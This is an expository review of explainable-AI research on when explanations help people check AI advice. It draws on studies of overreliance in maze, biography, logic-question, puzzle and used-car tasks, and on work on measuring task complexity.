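# What Makes an Explanation Useful as the Domain Grows Complex

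## Explanations, their audiences and what makes a domain complex

An explanation of a system is information a person receives about why the system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. A local explanation covers a single output. For example, a woman may learn that her bank refused her a loan because she had missed two payments. An engineer who reads through everything the loan software does with an application has a global explanation, which covers how the system behaves in general. Most experiments on whether explanations help people come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine learning systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments differ in who received the explanation, what they wanted it for and how hard the task was.

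### The audience, and what counts as useful

Whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener already believes. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) formalizes this. A person observes a phenomenon *T*, such as a delivery robot stopping in an empty corridor. The person's model of the robot, together with background beliefs *B*, does not account for the stop. An explanation *X* is whatever the explainer adds to *B* so that *T* follows, such as the fact that the robot's sensor registers glass doors as walls. The same statement would explain nothing to a technician who already knew about the sensor.

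The audience of an explanation is the people who receive it, along with their knowledge, goals and available time. Different audiences ask different questions about the same system. In the examples from *GFGE* (2026), a developer may inspect the data and the model's structure, a specialist may ask whether a prediction agrees with what is known in the field, and a person subject to a decision may ask why it happened or what would change it. One person's goals can also diverge. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which presents a model of how people come to understand explanations, separates a person's goals for the explanation, such as judging whether a prediction is accurate, from the goals of the task, such as finishing quickly.

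An explanation's usefulness is the measured improvement in what its audience can do, minus the effort of reading it. The improvement has to be measured because nobody can observe interpretability directly, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Researchers can instead vary how they present a system and record what people do with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives worked definitions of suitable tasks. In its debugging example, a developer receives test data, a model's predictions and explanations of those predictions, and has to repair the model. The score is the share of the test data that the repaired model labels correctly. The explanations are useful to the extent that the increase in that share outweighs the time the developer spends on them.

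### Four uses

People use explanations to predict a system, to decide with its advice, to learn from it and to find its faults.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's output after seeing explanations. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 1,000 participants worked out what a model would output for a given input, and then for a slightly changed version of that input. Outside such studies, people make these predictions from a mental model, their picture of how the system works. Few people need to predict a system's output for its own sake, so a simulation test often serves as a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the task the explanation is meant to support.

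When a system advises on a decision, the person sees its recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final choice. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten scored people this way, while another ten also considered what each person had decided before seeing the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by outcome. If two borrowers file identical applications and one repays while the other defaults, the usual definition makes following the same advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper proposes judging reliance by whether the system was more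 likely than the person to be right. The objection is strongest where chance determines the outcome. How often people catch a wrong output depends partly on the verification cost, which is the time and mental effort needed to check an output using its explanation.

Learning concerns what a person retains without the system. Fok and Weld suggest that if a system outperforms people and its explanations convey the patterns it has learned, people may be able to apply those patterns to later cases themselves. But a learner can take in only so much. The cognitive window is the range of complexity within which an explanation helps; outside it, the explanation has no effect or does harm.

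Fault-finding covers debugging by a developer and auditing by an outsider. Fok and Weld describe a program that diagnoses lung cancer from CT scans and justifies a diagnosis by highlighting a mark outside the lung. A developer can tell from the highlighted mark that something is wrong with the program without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

An explanation can serve one of these uses and fail another, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments, most with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and some people saw the weight it gave each fact while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact model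 with its weights were best at predicting its output. But for the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's predictions were far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected those errors less than people who could not.

Two follow-up experiments help explain this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared. The weights seem to have taken up attention that people needed to notice the unusual apartment.

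### The main forms

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The scores usually appear as highlighted words in a text or as a ranked list for a table of data. Rules and decision trees give conditions that a reader can follow by hand, such as "if income is below this figure and more than one payment was missed, refuse". A tree can also be a simplified stand-in for a more complicated model, as the list of techniques in *XABPs* (2025) reflects.

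A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred rather than another, such as why a bank refused a loan rather than granting it. A counterfactual explanation is closely related and describes a change to the input that would have reversed the output.

Agents, meaning systems that act over many steps, need a different kind of explanation, called a policy summary. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its action in each situation, and a policy summary briefly describes, in words, pictures or selected episodes, how the agent behaves across situations. An agent commonly takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, as *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and someone who reads a separate explanation for each action may never see the larger plan.

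Free-text explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences, and language models now produce them on demand. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with retrieved passages and some with a model's written explanation. Both aids raised accuracy, and people worked much faster with the explanations than with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had neither aid.

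Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does. It depends only on the explanation and the system, while usefulness also depends on the audience and the task, so neither guarantees the other. Fok and Weld mention a printout of every weight in a large linear model, which is perfectly faithful but which no one could use to check a single decision. Conversely, a person may reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with an argument that played no part in finding it. The argument still helps others decide if they can check it. For a single isolated decision, Fok and Weld therefore rank faithfulness below ease of checking. They grant that faithfulness may matter for debugging and for learning what a system can do, and it is probably necessary for audits too.

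### Counting the complexity of a task

The usual starting point for measuring complexity is Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, who described any task by its product, the acts it requires and the information cues a person draws on. Three dimensions follow:

- Component complexity is the amount of distinct information and the number of distinct acts. Judging from a defendant's file whether he will reoffend may mean weighing his age, his prior convictions, the charge and several other facts.
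- Coordinative complexity comes from dependence between the parts. A hospital manager who schedules a day of operations has to fit surgeons, theatres and recovery beds around one another.
- Dynamic complexity arises when the task changes under way, as when new calls reach an ambulance dispatcher who is still assigning the last ones.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, applied the scheme to 127 papers, published between January 2019 and August 2022, in which people made decisions with AI help. Their worked example is a reoffending task with eight cues, made up of seven facts about the defendant plus the model's prediction. It has three steps, because the participant decides, reviews the prediction and decides again. Nothing changes during the task, so it scores (8, 3, 0).

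Leaving out extreme cases, the tasks in the review had between 1 and 23 cues, with an average of 6.9. About a third had fewer than five, 40% had five to nine and 26% had more. Tasks rarely changed while under way, with 95% scoring between 0 and 2 on the dynamic dimension. Very few of the papers varied or controlled complexity. Over 93% of the simple tasks had low stakes and needed no special knowledge. Complex tasks looked more like real work, but they varied so much in type, stakes and form of explanation that Salimzadeh and colleagues thought it hard to apply findings from one to another. Raees and Papangelis report that studies of reliance still often ignore task difficulty, and 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants.

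Some of the published scores show what the counts capture:

| Task | Studies listed | Cues | Steps | Dynamic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 4 | 3–5 | 12–216 | 0 |
| Medical diagnosis | 3 | 6–7 | 1–240 | 0–2 |
| House price prediction | 3 | 9–12 | 15–40 | 0–12 |
| Reoffending prediction | 5 | 8–132 | 10–200 | 0–50 |

The steps column mostly measures session length. Wood's coordinative dimension concerns interdependence within the task, as *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) explains, but Salimzadeh and colleagues count every case a participant handles as a further step. Fifty bail decisions therefore score 100, even if they are unrelated.

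The counts are also designed to exclude the person. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, define complexity in terms of person, task and situation, so the same task can be harder for a novice. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, separate task complexity from the person's experience by fixing the number of cues and acts in advance and treating felt workload as an outcome. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conversational assistant or a dashboard of charts. The assistant lowered workload overall and sped up the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks grew more complex. The study tested an assistant rather than an explanation, but its result is a reason not to assume that an aid that works on a simple task will also work on a complex one.

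### Effort difficulty and decision difficulty

The number of cues in a task does not measure how hard it is to settle on an answer once all the cues are in view. Pricing a house involves more cues than diagnosing a patient, but few doctors would call it the more complex task.

Effort difficulty is how much work it takes to find an answer that is clear once found. A maze is the standard example. Finding the way out of a large maze may require trying every branch, but anyone can then check the route by tracing it, in time proportional to its length. A larger maze takes more work to solve, but the answer is no less certain once found.

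Decision difficulty is how hard it is to choose between several plausible answers, however much effort is spent. Suppose a CT scan shows a small grey spot that could be an early tumour or an old scar. The radiologist finds it in seconds, but another hour with the image may leave her no surer, and a colleague may read it the other way. If a program answers "tumour" and highlights the spot, she learns which part of the image drove the output, but the highlight only marks a spot she had already found.

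Psychologists who study groups make a similar distinction. Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos that places tasks on a scale from intellective, where a group member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others, to judgmental, where no answer is demonstrably correct. Predicting human behaviour adds a further obstacle, because whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

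*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three common measures of how difficult a decision is: how much the chooser can expect to gain given what she understands, how randomly she chooses, and how confident she is of having chosen correctly. The paper proves that the three are in general unrelated, so one choice can be harder than another on one measure and easier on a different one. Expected gain and confidence do coincide in tasks that pay only for correct answers, as many laboratory tasks do. An experimenter who reports that an explanation made a choice easier should therefore name the measure used.

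Many real tasks combine both difficulties. A lawyer may need a week to find the relevant clauses in a merger file and then face an open question about what they mean. But most of the cleanest evidence on explanations concerns effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) made their task harder by enlarging a maze. They say they do not know how their account would apply to tasks without a correct answer, such as judging whether a comment is toxic.

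### Domain, system and explanation

The domain, the system and the explanation can each be simple or complex, independently of the other two. A neural network that tells cats from dogs may contain millions of parameters, although the task is easy for people. Forecasting crime is hard, but a court can use a points table short enough to memorise. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* measures a system's complexity by counting operations, and treats the count at which people can no longer follow the model as an upper limit on its interpretability. The explanation of either system can be short or long. For example, it might highlight a single patch of an image to explain the network's output, or give several pages of commentary on the points table.

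The apartment experiments separated the three by keeping the domain fixed while varying whether the model used two facts or eight and whether people saw its weights. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at both predicting the model and estimating prices.

An explanation also adds work to the task it accompanies. Salimzadeh and colleagues count highlighted key features as one extra cue and a counterfactual as two, since the reader has to take in both which facts would change and their new values. For additive feature attribution, they assume that the reader can alter any fact and watch the prediction change, so the count rises steeply with the number of facts. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of *n* facts, and the reader already had the *n* single facts, so the explanation adds 2ⁿ − 1 − *n*, or 120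 for seven facts. Since no reader works through 120 combinations, the figure is better read as the number of combinations the explanation makes available than as a measure of effort.

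## When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

Reading an explanation takes effort, which people can avoid by simply accepting a program's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this choice to explain overreliance. A person given an AI's answer can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the answer, or can rely on the AI. Each option has drawbacks, mainly effort and time, and benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. In their account, people weigh these, often without noticing, and choose the option that seems to offer more. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance if it makes engaging easy enough to be worthwhile.

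Suppose a clerk earns 10 cents for every invoice she files under the right code, and a program suggests codes that are right 80% of the time. If she accepts every suggestion, she earns an average of 8 cents an invoice. Perfect checking would raise that to 10 cents, so it is worth doing only if the effort matters less to her than the extra 2 cents. If she has to search a long contract to check a code, she will probably accept the suggestion unchecked. But she has a reason to check if the program shows her the clause that determines the code, because she only needs to glance at it.

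Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it. A common interpretation was that simply having an explanation makes people trust a system more. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the tasks. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke the meal into its ingredients. To check the total, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was no easier than judging the whole plate.

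### Five maze studies

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which they could make harder at will. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. The small mazes were 10×10 grids, the medium ones 25×25 and the large ones 50×50. A simulated AI named an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which showed the route to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it, usually for $4 per 20 minutes. A total of 731 people took part, though the second and third studies reused data from earlier ones.

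Study 1 compared 170 people who saw only the AI's answer with 170 who also saw the route highlighted on the maze. Half of each group did small and medium mazes, and the other half did large ones. Among people who saw only the answer, overreliance was much higher in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes. In small mazes it made no detectable difference, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one.

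The table gives the main estimates from the first four studies. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Study | Comparison | Mazes | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Answer only, against highlighted route | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Answer only, against highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Answer only, against highlighted route | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
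| 2 | Highlighted route, against written route | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| 2 | Highlighted route, against written route | Large | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| 3 | Answer only, against route that stops at the wall | Large | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| 4 | Low bonus, against high bonus | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Answer only, against highlighted route | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These estimates cannot be percentage points, because one interval in Study 3 runs from 5 to 154, but they look like log-odds. If so, the 1.74 for large mazes means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route. Study 1 is good evidence that the route helped in large mazes, the hardest ones, but much weaker evidence that it did nothing in the others. The interval for small mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in large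 mazes, and the estimate for medium mazes leans towards a benefit.

In Study 2, another 170 people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, in both medium and large mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between the written directions and no explanation at any maze size, which counts against the idea that any explanation increases trust.

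Study 3 was an exploratory test of how low overreliance could go. In one version, the highlighted route stopped at the wall the AI had crossed. In another, everything beyond that wall was blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result has little relevance to practical systems, because a program that could detect the crossed wall could reject that exit instead of suggesting it.

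In Study 4, 114 people did large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance, in a new sample, which makes the large-maze result the best supported of the set.

Study 5 measured how much people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an added explanation for 50. Taking the explanation lowered the next offer for it to 25 credits, and declining raised it to 75. After five such choices, the value they placed on the explanation was 100 credits minus the last offer. They gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they also gave up 19 more credits, or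 about 2 cents, for a highlighted route than for a written one (10 to 28). The highlighted route had not measurably reduced overreliance in medium mazes, so participants may have valued it more for saving effort than for avoiding mistakes.

People also seem to ration their attention in more ordinary tasks. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. They spent less than five seconds on this last step in 44.8% of cases, and took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues also hid an attention test in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. They concede that they hid it too well.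 The test also came in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, and someone who already has the same answer as the AI has little to gain from reading its reasons.

### Easy and hard biographies

Enlarging a maze only makes it take more effort to solve. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations for tasks where the answer is in doubt. Its 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The interface showed a simple classifier's answer above the text. For 97 participants, it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer. A hard biography takes about as long to read as an easy one, but it fits more than one profession. For example, someone who lectures on memory and sees patients could be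 a professor or a psychologist.

Overreliance can only show up where the system is wrong, so Zhang and colleagues chose 14 biographies that the classifier had mislabelled. They also made sure that the most common answer among 12 volunteers differed from the classifier's. Otherwise, a participant who agreed with the classifier might have made the same mistake independently. Each participant labelled nine of the 14 without help, then saw the other five with the classifier's answers, mixed with 14 biographies that it had labelled correctly.

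The unaided answers gave each biography a difficulty score:

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most common answer. With five professions to choose from, that share cannot fall below 0.2, so *d* runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the answers split evenly. If 80% of people choose the same profession, *d* is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.25. The score measures only disagreement, so a biography that everyone misreads in the same way counts as easy. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1 (92% agreement) to 0.66 (47% agreement).

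Participants agreed with the classifier's wrong answers more often as the biographies became harder. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words agreed with wrong answers less often than people who didn't. This gap shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed slightly more often. At a score of roughly 0.5, the two groups are estimated to agree with the wrong answer equally often, about 60% of the time.

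Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies and to increase overreliance on hard ones, so the benefit on easy ones surprised them. The evidence for the pattern is moderate. The interaction between difficulty and highlights was significant for agreement with wrong answers (*p* = .039) but not for accuracy (*p* = .118). They also sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, compared how far the classifier had moved the groups with and without highlights from their unaided answers, and found no significant difference at any level. Difficulty varied across only 14 biographies, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the trend.

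### What makes checking possible

In the maze studies, explanations helped most on the hardest version of the task, while in the biography study they helped only on the easiest. These results are compatible because the mazes varied in effort difficulty and the biographies varied in decision difficulty.

Highlighting a route through a large maze saves people from having to search for one. They can easily check the route because everyone knows that it may not cross a wall. The highlighting saves more work as the maze gets larger.

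When a biography is ambiguous, highlighting words doesn't save the reader any searching. The reader finishes the whole text within a minute and is still unsure, because it supports two answers. The highlights may show that the word "patients" pushed the classifier towards "physician". A reader who is sure that the person is a psychologist can dismiss this, since psychologists have patients too, but it doesn't help someone torn between the two professions decide.

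An explanation therefore helps someone check an answer if it reduces the work of checking and the person has some standard for judging the answer. It can save more work when effort difficulty is higher. But greater decision difficulty weakens the person's standard, and a lack of domain knowledge can too.

This reading fits both studies, but neither was designed to test it, and they differed in their explanations as well as their tasks. A highlighted route is a complete argument for an exit, whereas highlighted words are only a partial record of what influenced a classifier. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their findings might not extend to incomplete highlights of this kind. A direct test would vary the explanation within each task. For example, some people could get a large maze with a heat map of the squares that influenced the AI, which would probably help them very little. Others could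 get an ambiguous biography with a link to the person's professional licence, which would let them check the AI's answer immediately.

The benefit on easy biographies is also hard to explain with the cost-benefit account. If a person can already tell the profession from the text, highlights save almost no effort and should make little difference. They may help there by exposing an obviously bad reason instead.

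### Why most answers are hard to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone (complementary performance) only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Their model of a checkable task comes from computer science. The task is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. Finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each line once. A highlighted route through a maze is likewise quicker to check than to find.

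Even in a maze, a legal route proves the AI's answer right, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove it wrong. The AI's argument has failed, but another route may still lead to the same exit. If the task is to find which of three exits is closest to the start, highlighting a route to one of them helps little, because the others may be closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each of the three exits would solve the problem. But a highlighted route proves only that a route of that length exists, so the reader would have to trust that no shorter one does.

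Most explanations in AI-advised decisions offer even less than this. They report which features influenced the system, and Fok and Weld describe two ways in which that fails:

- A wrong answer can have a plausible reason. A program that labels a film review "positive" may highlight its praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise really is there, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find that out.
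- A right answer can have a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer and make a mistake. Even if they avoid that, they still have to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved them no time.

Highlights make an answer checkable only when the highlighted text is enough to establish it. For example, if someone asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer.

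As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three the team did better than either alone even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

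The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The classification is also not obvious. Two of the experiments asked multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave written arguments as explanations, but Fok and Weld count only the one with interactive arguments as verifiable. A stricter test would have independent judges rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone sees how people performed with it.

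### When raising a doubt does harm

Catching an error is only half the work, because the person then has to find the right answer. An invented example shows how much this matters. A program identifies mushrooms from photographs and marks the features behind each identification. A forager accepts its answer unless the marked features make her doubt it, in which case she identifies the mushroom herself. Her accuracy is

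accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + [(1 − *p*)*c* + *pf*]*h*

where *p* is the program's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the explanations expose, *f* is the share of its correct answers that they lead her to doubt, and *h* is her own accuracy once she is in doubt. The first term covers the correct answers she accepts. The square brackets contain every answer she doubts, and she gets a share *h* of those right.

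Suppose *p* is 0.8, *c* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05, and she looks at 100 photographs. The program gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The explanations expose ten errors and cast doubt on four correct answers, so she accepts 76 correct identifications and reconsiders 14. With common woodland species, she gets 60% of those 14 right, which adds 8.4 correct identifications and brings her to 84.4%. She would have scored 80% by accepting everything, so the explanations help.

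She then moves on to a group of small brown mushrooms that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the program and its explanations work as well as before, but her own accuracy is now 20%. She gets only 2.8 of the 14 reconsidered photographs right on average, and her overall accuracy is 78.8%. The explanations still expose half of the errors, but she would now do better to ignore them.

Four of the 14 answers she doubts were right to begin with, so reconsidering the 14 helps only if her own accuracy is above 4/14, or about 29%. In general, explanations improve on blind acceptance if *h* is greater than *pf* / [(1 − *p*)*c* + *pf*].

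The example probably overstates how much explanations help in hard domains, because it assumes that she spots errors as well as before. Someone who cannot identify a mushroom will usually be worse at noticing a bad reason. If *c* fell to 0.2 and *f* rose to 0.1 for the small brown mushrooms, her accuracy would drop to 74.4%.

With a perfect check, people never doubt a correct answer, so *f* is 0 and the formula reduces to *p* + (1 − *p*)*ch*, which cannot fall below *p*. Even a very inaccurate AI does not lower people's accuracy if they can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld give an extreme example in which an AI is right only 10% of the time but its explanations reveal exactly when. A person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with its help, and one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

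### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Language models can now argue for an answer in ordinary sentences, which might make more answers checkable. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The participants were 80 university students in technical subjects, split into four groups of 20. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. A wrong answer counted as corrected only if the participant chose the right one instead.

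| What people saw with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| A probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw the model's explanations beat the 60% that the AI scored alone. These explanations added 24 points of accuracy over seeing the answer only, 16 from accepting more of the AI's correct answers and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is clear even in groups this small. The gain in corrections is less certain, because people corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with the explanations and 22 of 80 without them. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy,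 which suggests a copying error in one of them. Because no group answered the questions without the AI, the study cannot establish complementary performance in the full sense.

The result still complicates Fok and Weld's claim about tasks. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld list among those that did not allow verification. In the new study, people given those explanations scored below the AI alone, while people given the model's explanations scored well above it on the same questions. An LSAT question has a correct answer that an argument can demonstrate, so the failure of one set of explanations does not show that answers to the task are hard to check. The prompt may also have mattered. The model was prompted to write a sentence or two on every option, so readers could probably compare the argument for the suggested answer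 with the arguments for the others.

Cohen and colleagues found no such gain on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. They gave 100 students ten hard puzzles. In every group that had an AI's help, the AI was again right on six. Students without an AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw its answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities did not significantly change their scores. People with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, but the differences between groups were not significant.

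In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the answer first and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

A RAVEN puzzle is hard mostly because finding the rule takes effort, and the right rule is usually clear once found. Explanations should therefore have helped, but they didn't, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that their form got in the way. A reader has to translate sentences about shapes and positions back into the picture, whereas an argument about an LSAT question is already in words. The written directions in the maze studies had the same drawback and didn't help either.

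Another possible reason is that the students' accuracy on their own was only 24.6%. A student who correctly doubted the AI would still usually choose a wrong panel, which the study would not count as a correction. The two tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations and was prompted only for the reasons behind its chosen answer. These possible causes cannot be separated using the experiments.

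### Used cars

An explanation can also improve accuracy without helping anyone check the answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw the photographs and specifications of 16 cars, along with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

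The explanations raised accuracy by about three points, a significant gain on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance (*p* = .025). With explanations, people followed correct advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%), but they overrode incorrect advice about as often as without them (37.7% against 40.0%, *p* = .515). The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree, but there is no evidence that they made people better at telling good advice from bad.

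Agreeing more often improves accuracy when the adviser is usually right. Three quarters of the AI's advice was correct, so the extra agreement with correct advice added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy, while the small drop in overriding bad advice subtracted about 0.6. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy. Every group was also less accurate than the AI, with averages from 61.8% to 66.9%, while someone who accepted all the advice could expect 75%.

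Mishra and colleagues also showed half of the participants the model's judgements from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two judgements agreed, participants who saw them followed correct advice more often than those who did not (80.0% against 70.8%), but overrode incorrect advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). The agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. When the judgements conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

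These results fit Fok and Weld's argument. The explanations justified the model's assessment that a price was fair using facts about the car that were already on the screen, so they gave a buyer who was unsure of the car's value nothing new to compare the price with. Recent sale prices of similar cars might have provided that comparison.

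## How much explanation a person can take in

An explanation can help someone check an answer only if she reads it and remembers it long enough to use it. Both take effort, and how much depends on the explanation's content as well as its length.

### Rule sets about aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured which kinds of complexity slowed readers the most. They hand-wrote small sets of rules like those that some machine learning programs produce. Each line gave a condition and a result, such as "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, it wants dairy or vegetables". Participants saw the rules, some facts about the alien and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal agreed with the rules. They had no prior knowledge of aliens to draw on, and every question introduced a new alien with its own rules.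 A second version kept the same structure but used symptoms and medicines.

The experiments varied three features of the rules:

- Length: a set had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the result in each line had up to 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: a set contained between one and five combinations of conditions that worked as a unit. For example, "windy" could stand for "the alien is coughing or checking the news". Some sets defined the name on a line of its own and then used it, while others wrote out the whole combination wherever it applied.
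- Repetition: each condition appeared between one and five times.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people online and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports similar experiments with 900 recruits, of whom 367 qualified. These experiments added two tasks, in which people chose a meal or medicine that would suit the alien, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation suited it.

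The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each result | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
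| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people more than anything else the researchers added. People took an estimated 18 to 34 seconds longer with a set that had five new concepts than with a set that had one. After a correction for the number of tests, this effect and the effect of naming held up in all four columns, but the effect of repetition held up in only one. Designers of rule-learning programs had often tried to keep rules from overlapping, and Lage and colleagues suggest that designers would do better to limit length and new concepts. The order of the effects is more trustworthy than their sizes, because an extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second.

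Accuracy changed much less. Lage and colleagues found that no change to the rules affected it significantly. In the first study, people made slightly more errors with longer sets and slightly fewer with more new concepts, but each result was significant only for medicines. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they mostly spent longer on harder questions. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply. A reader in a hurry would probably make mistakes where these participants slowed down.

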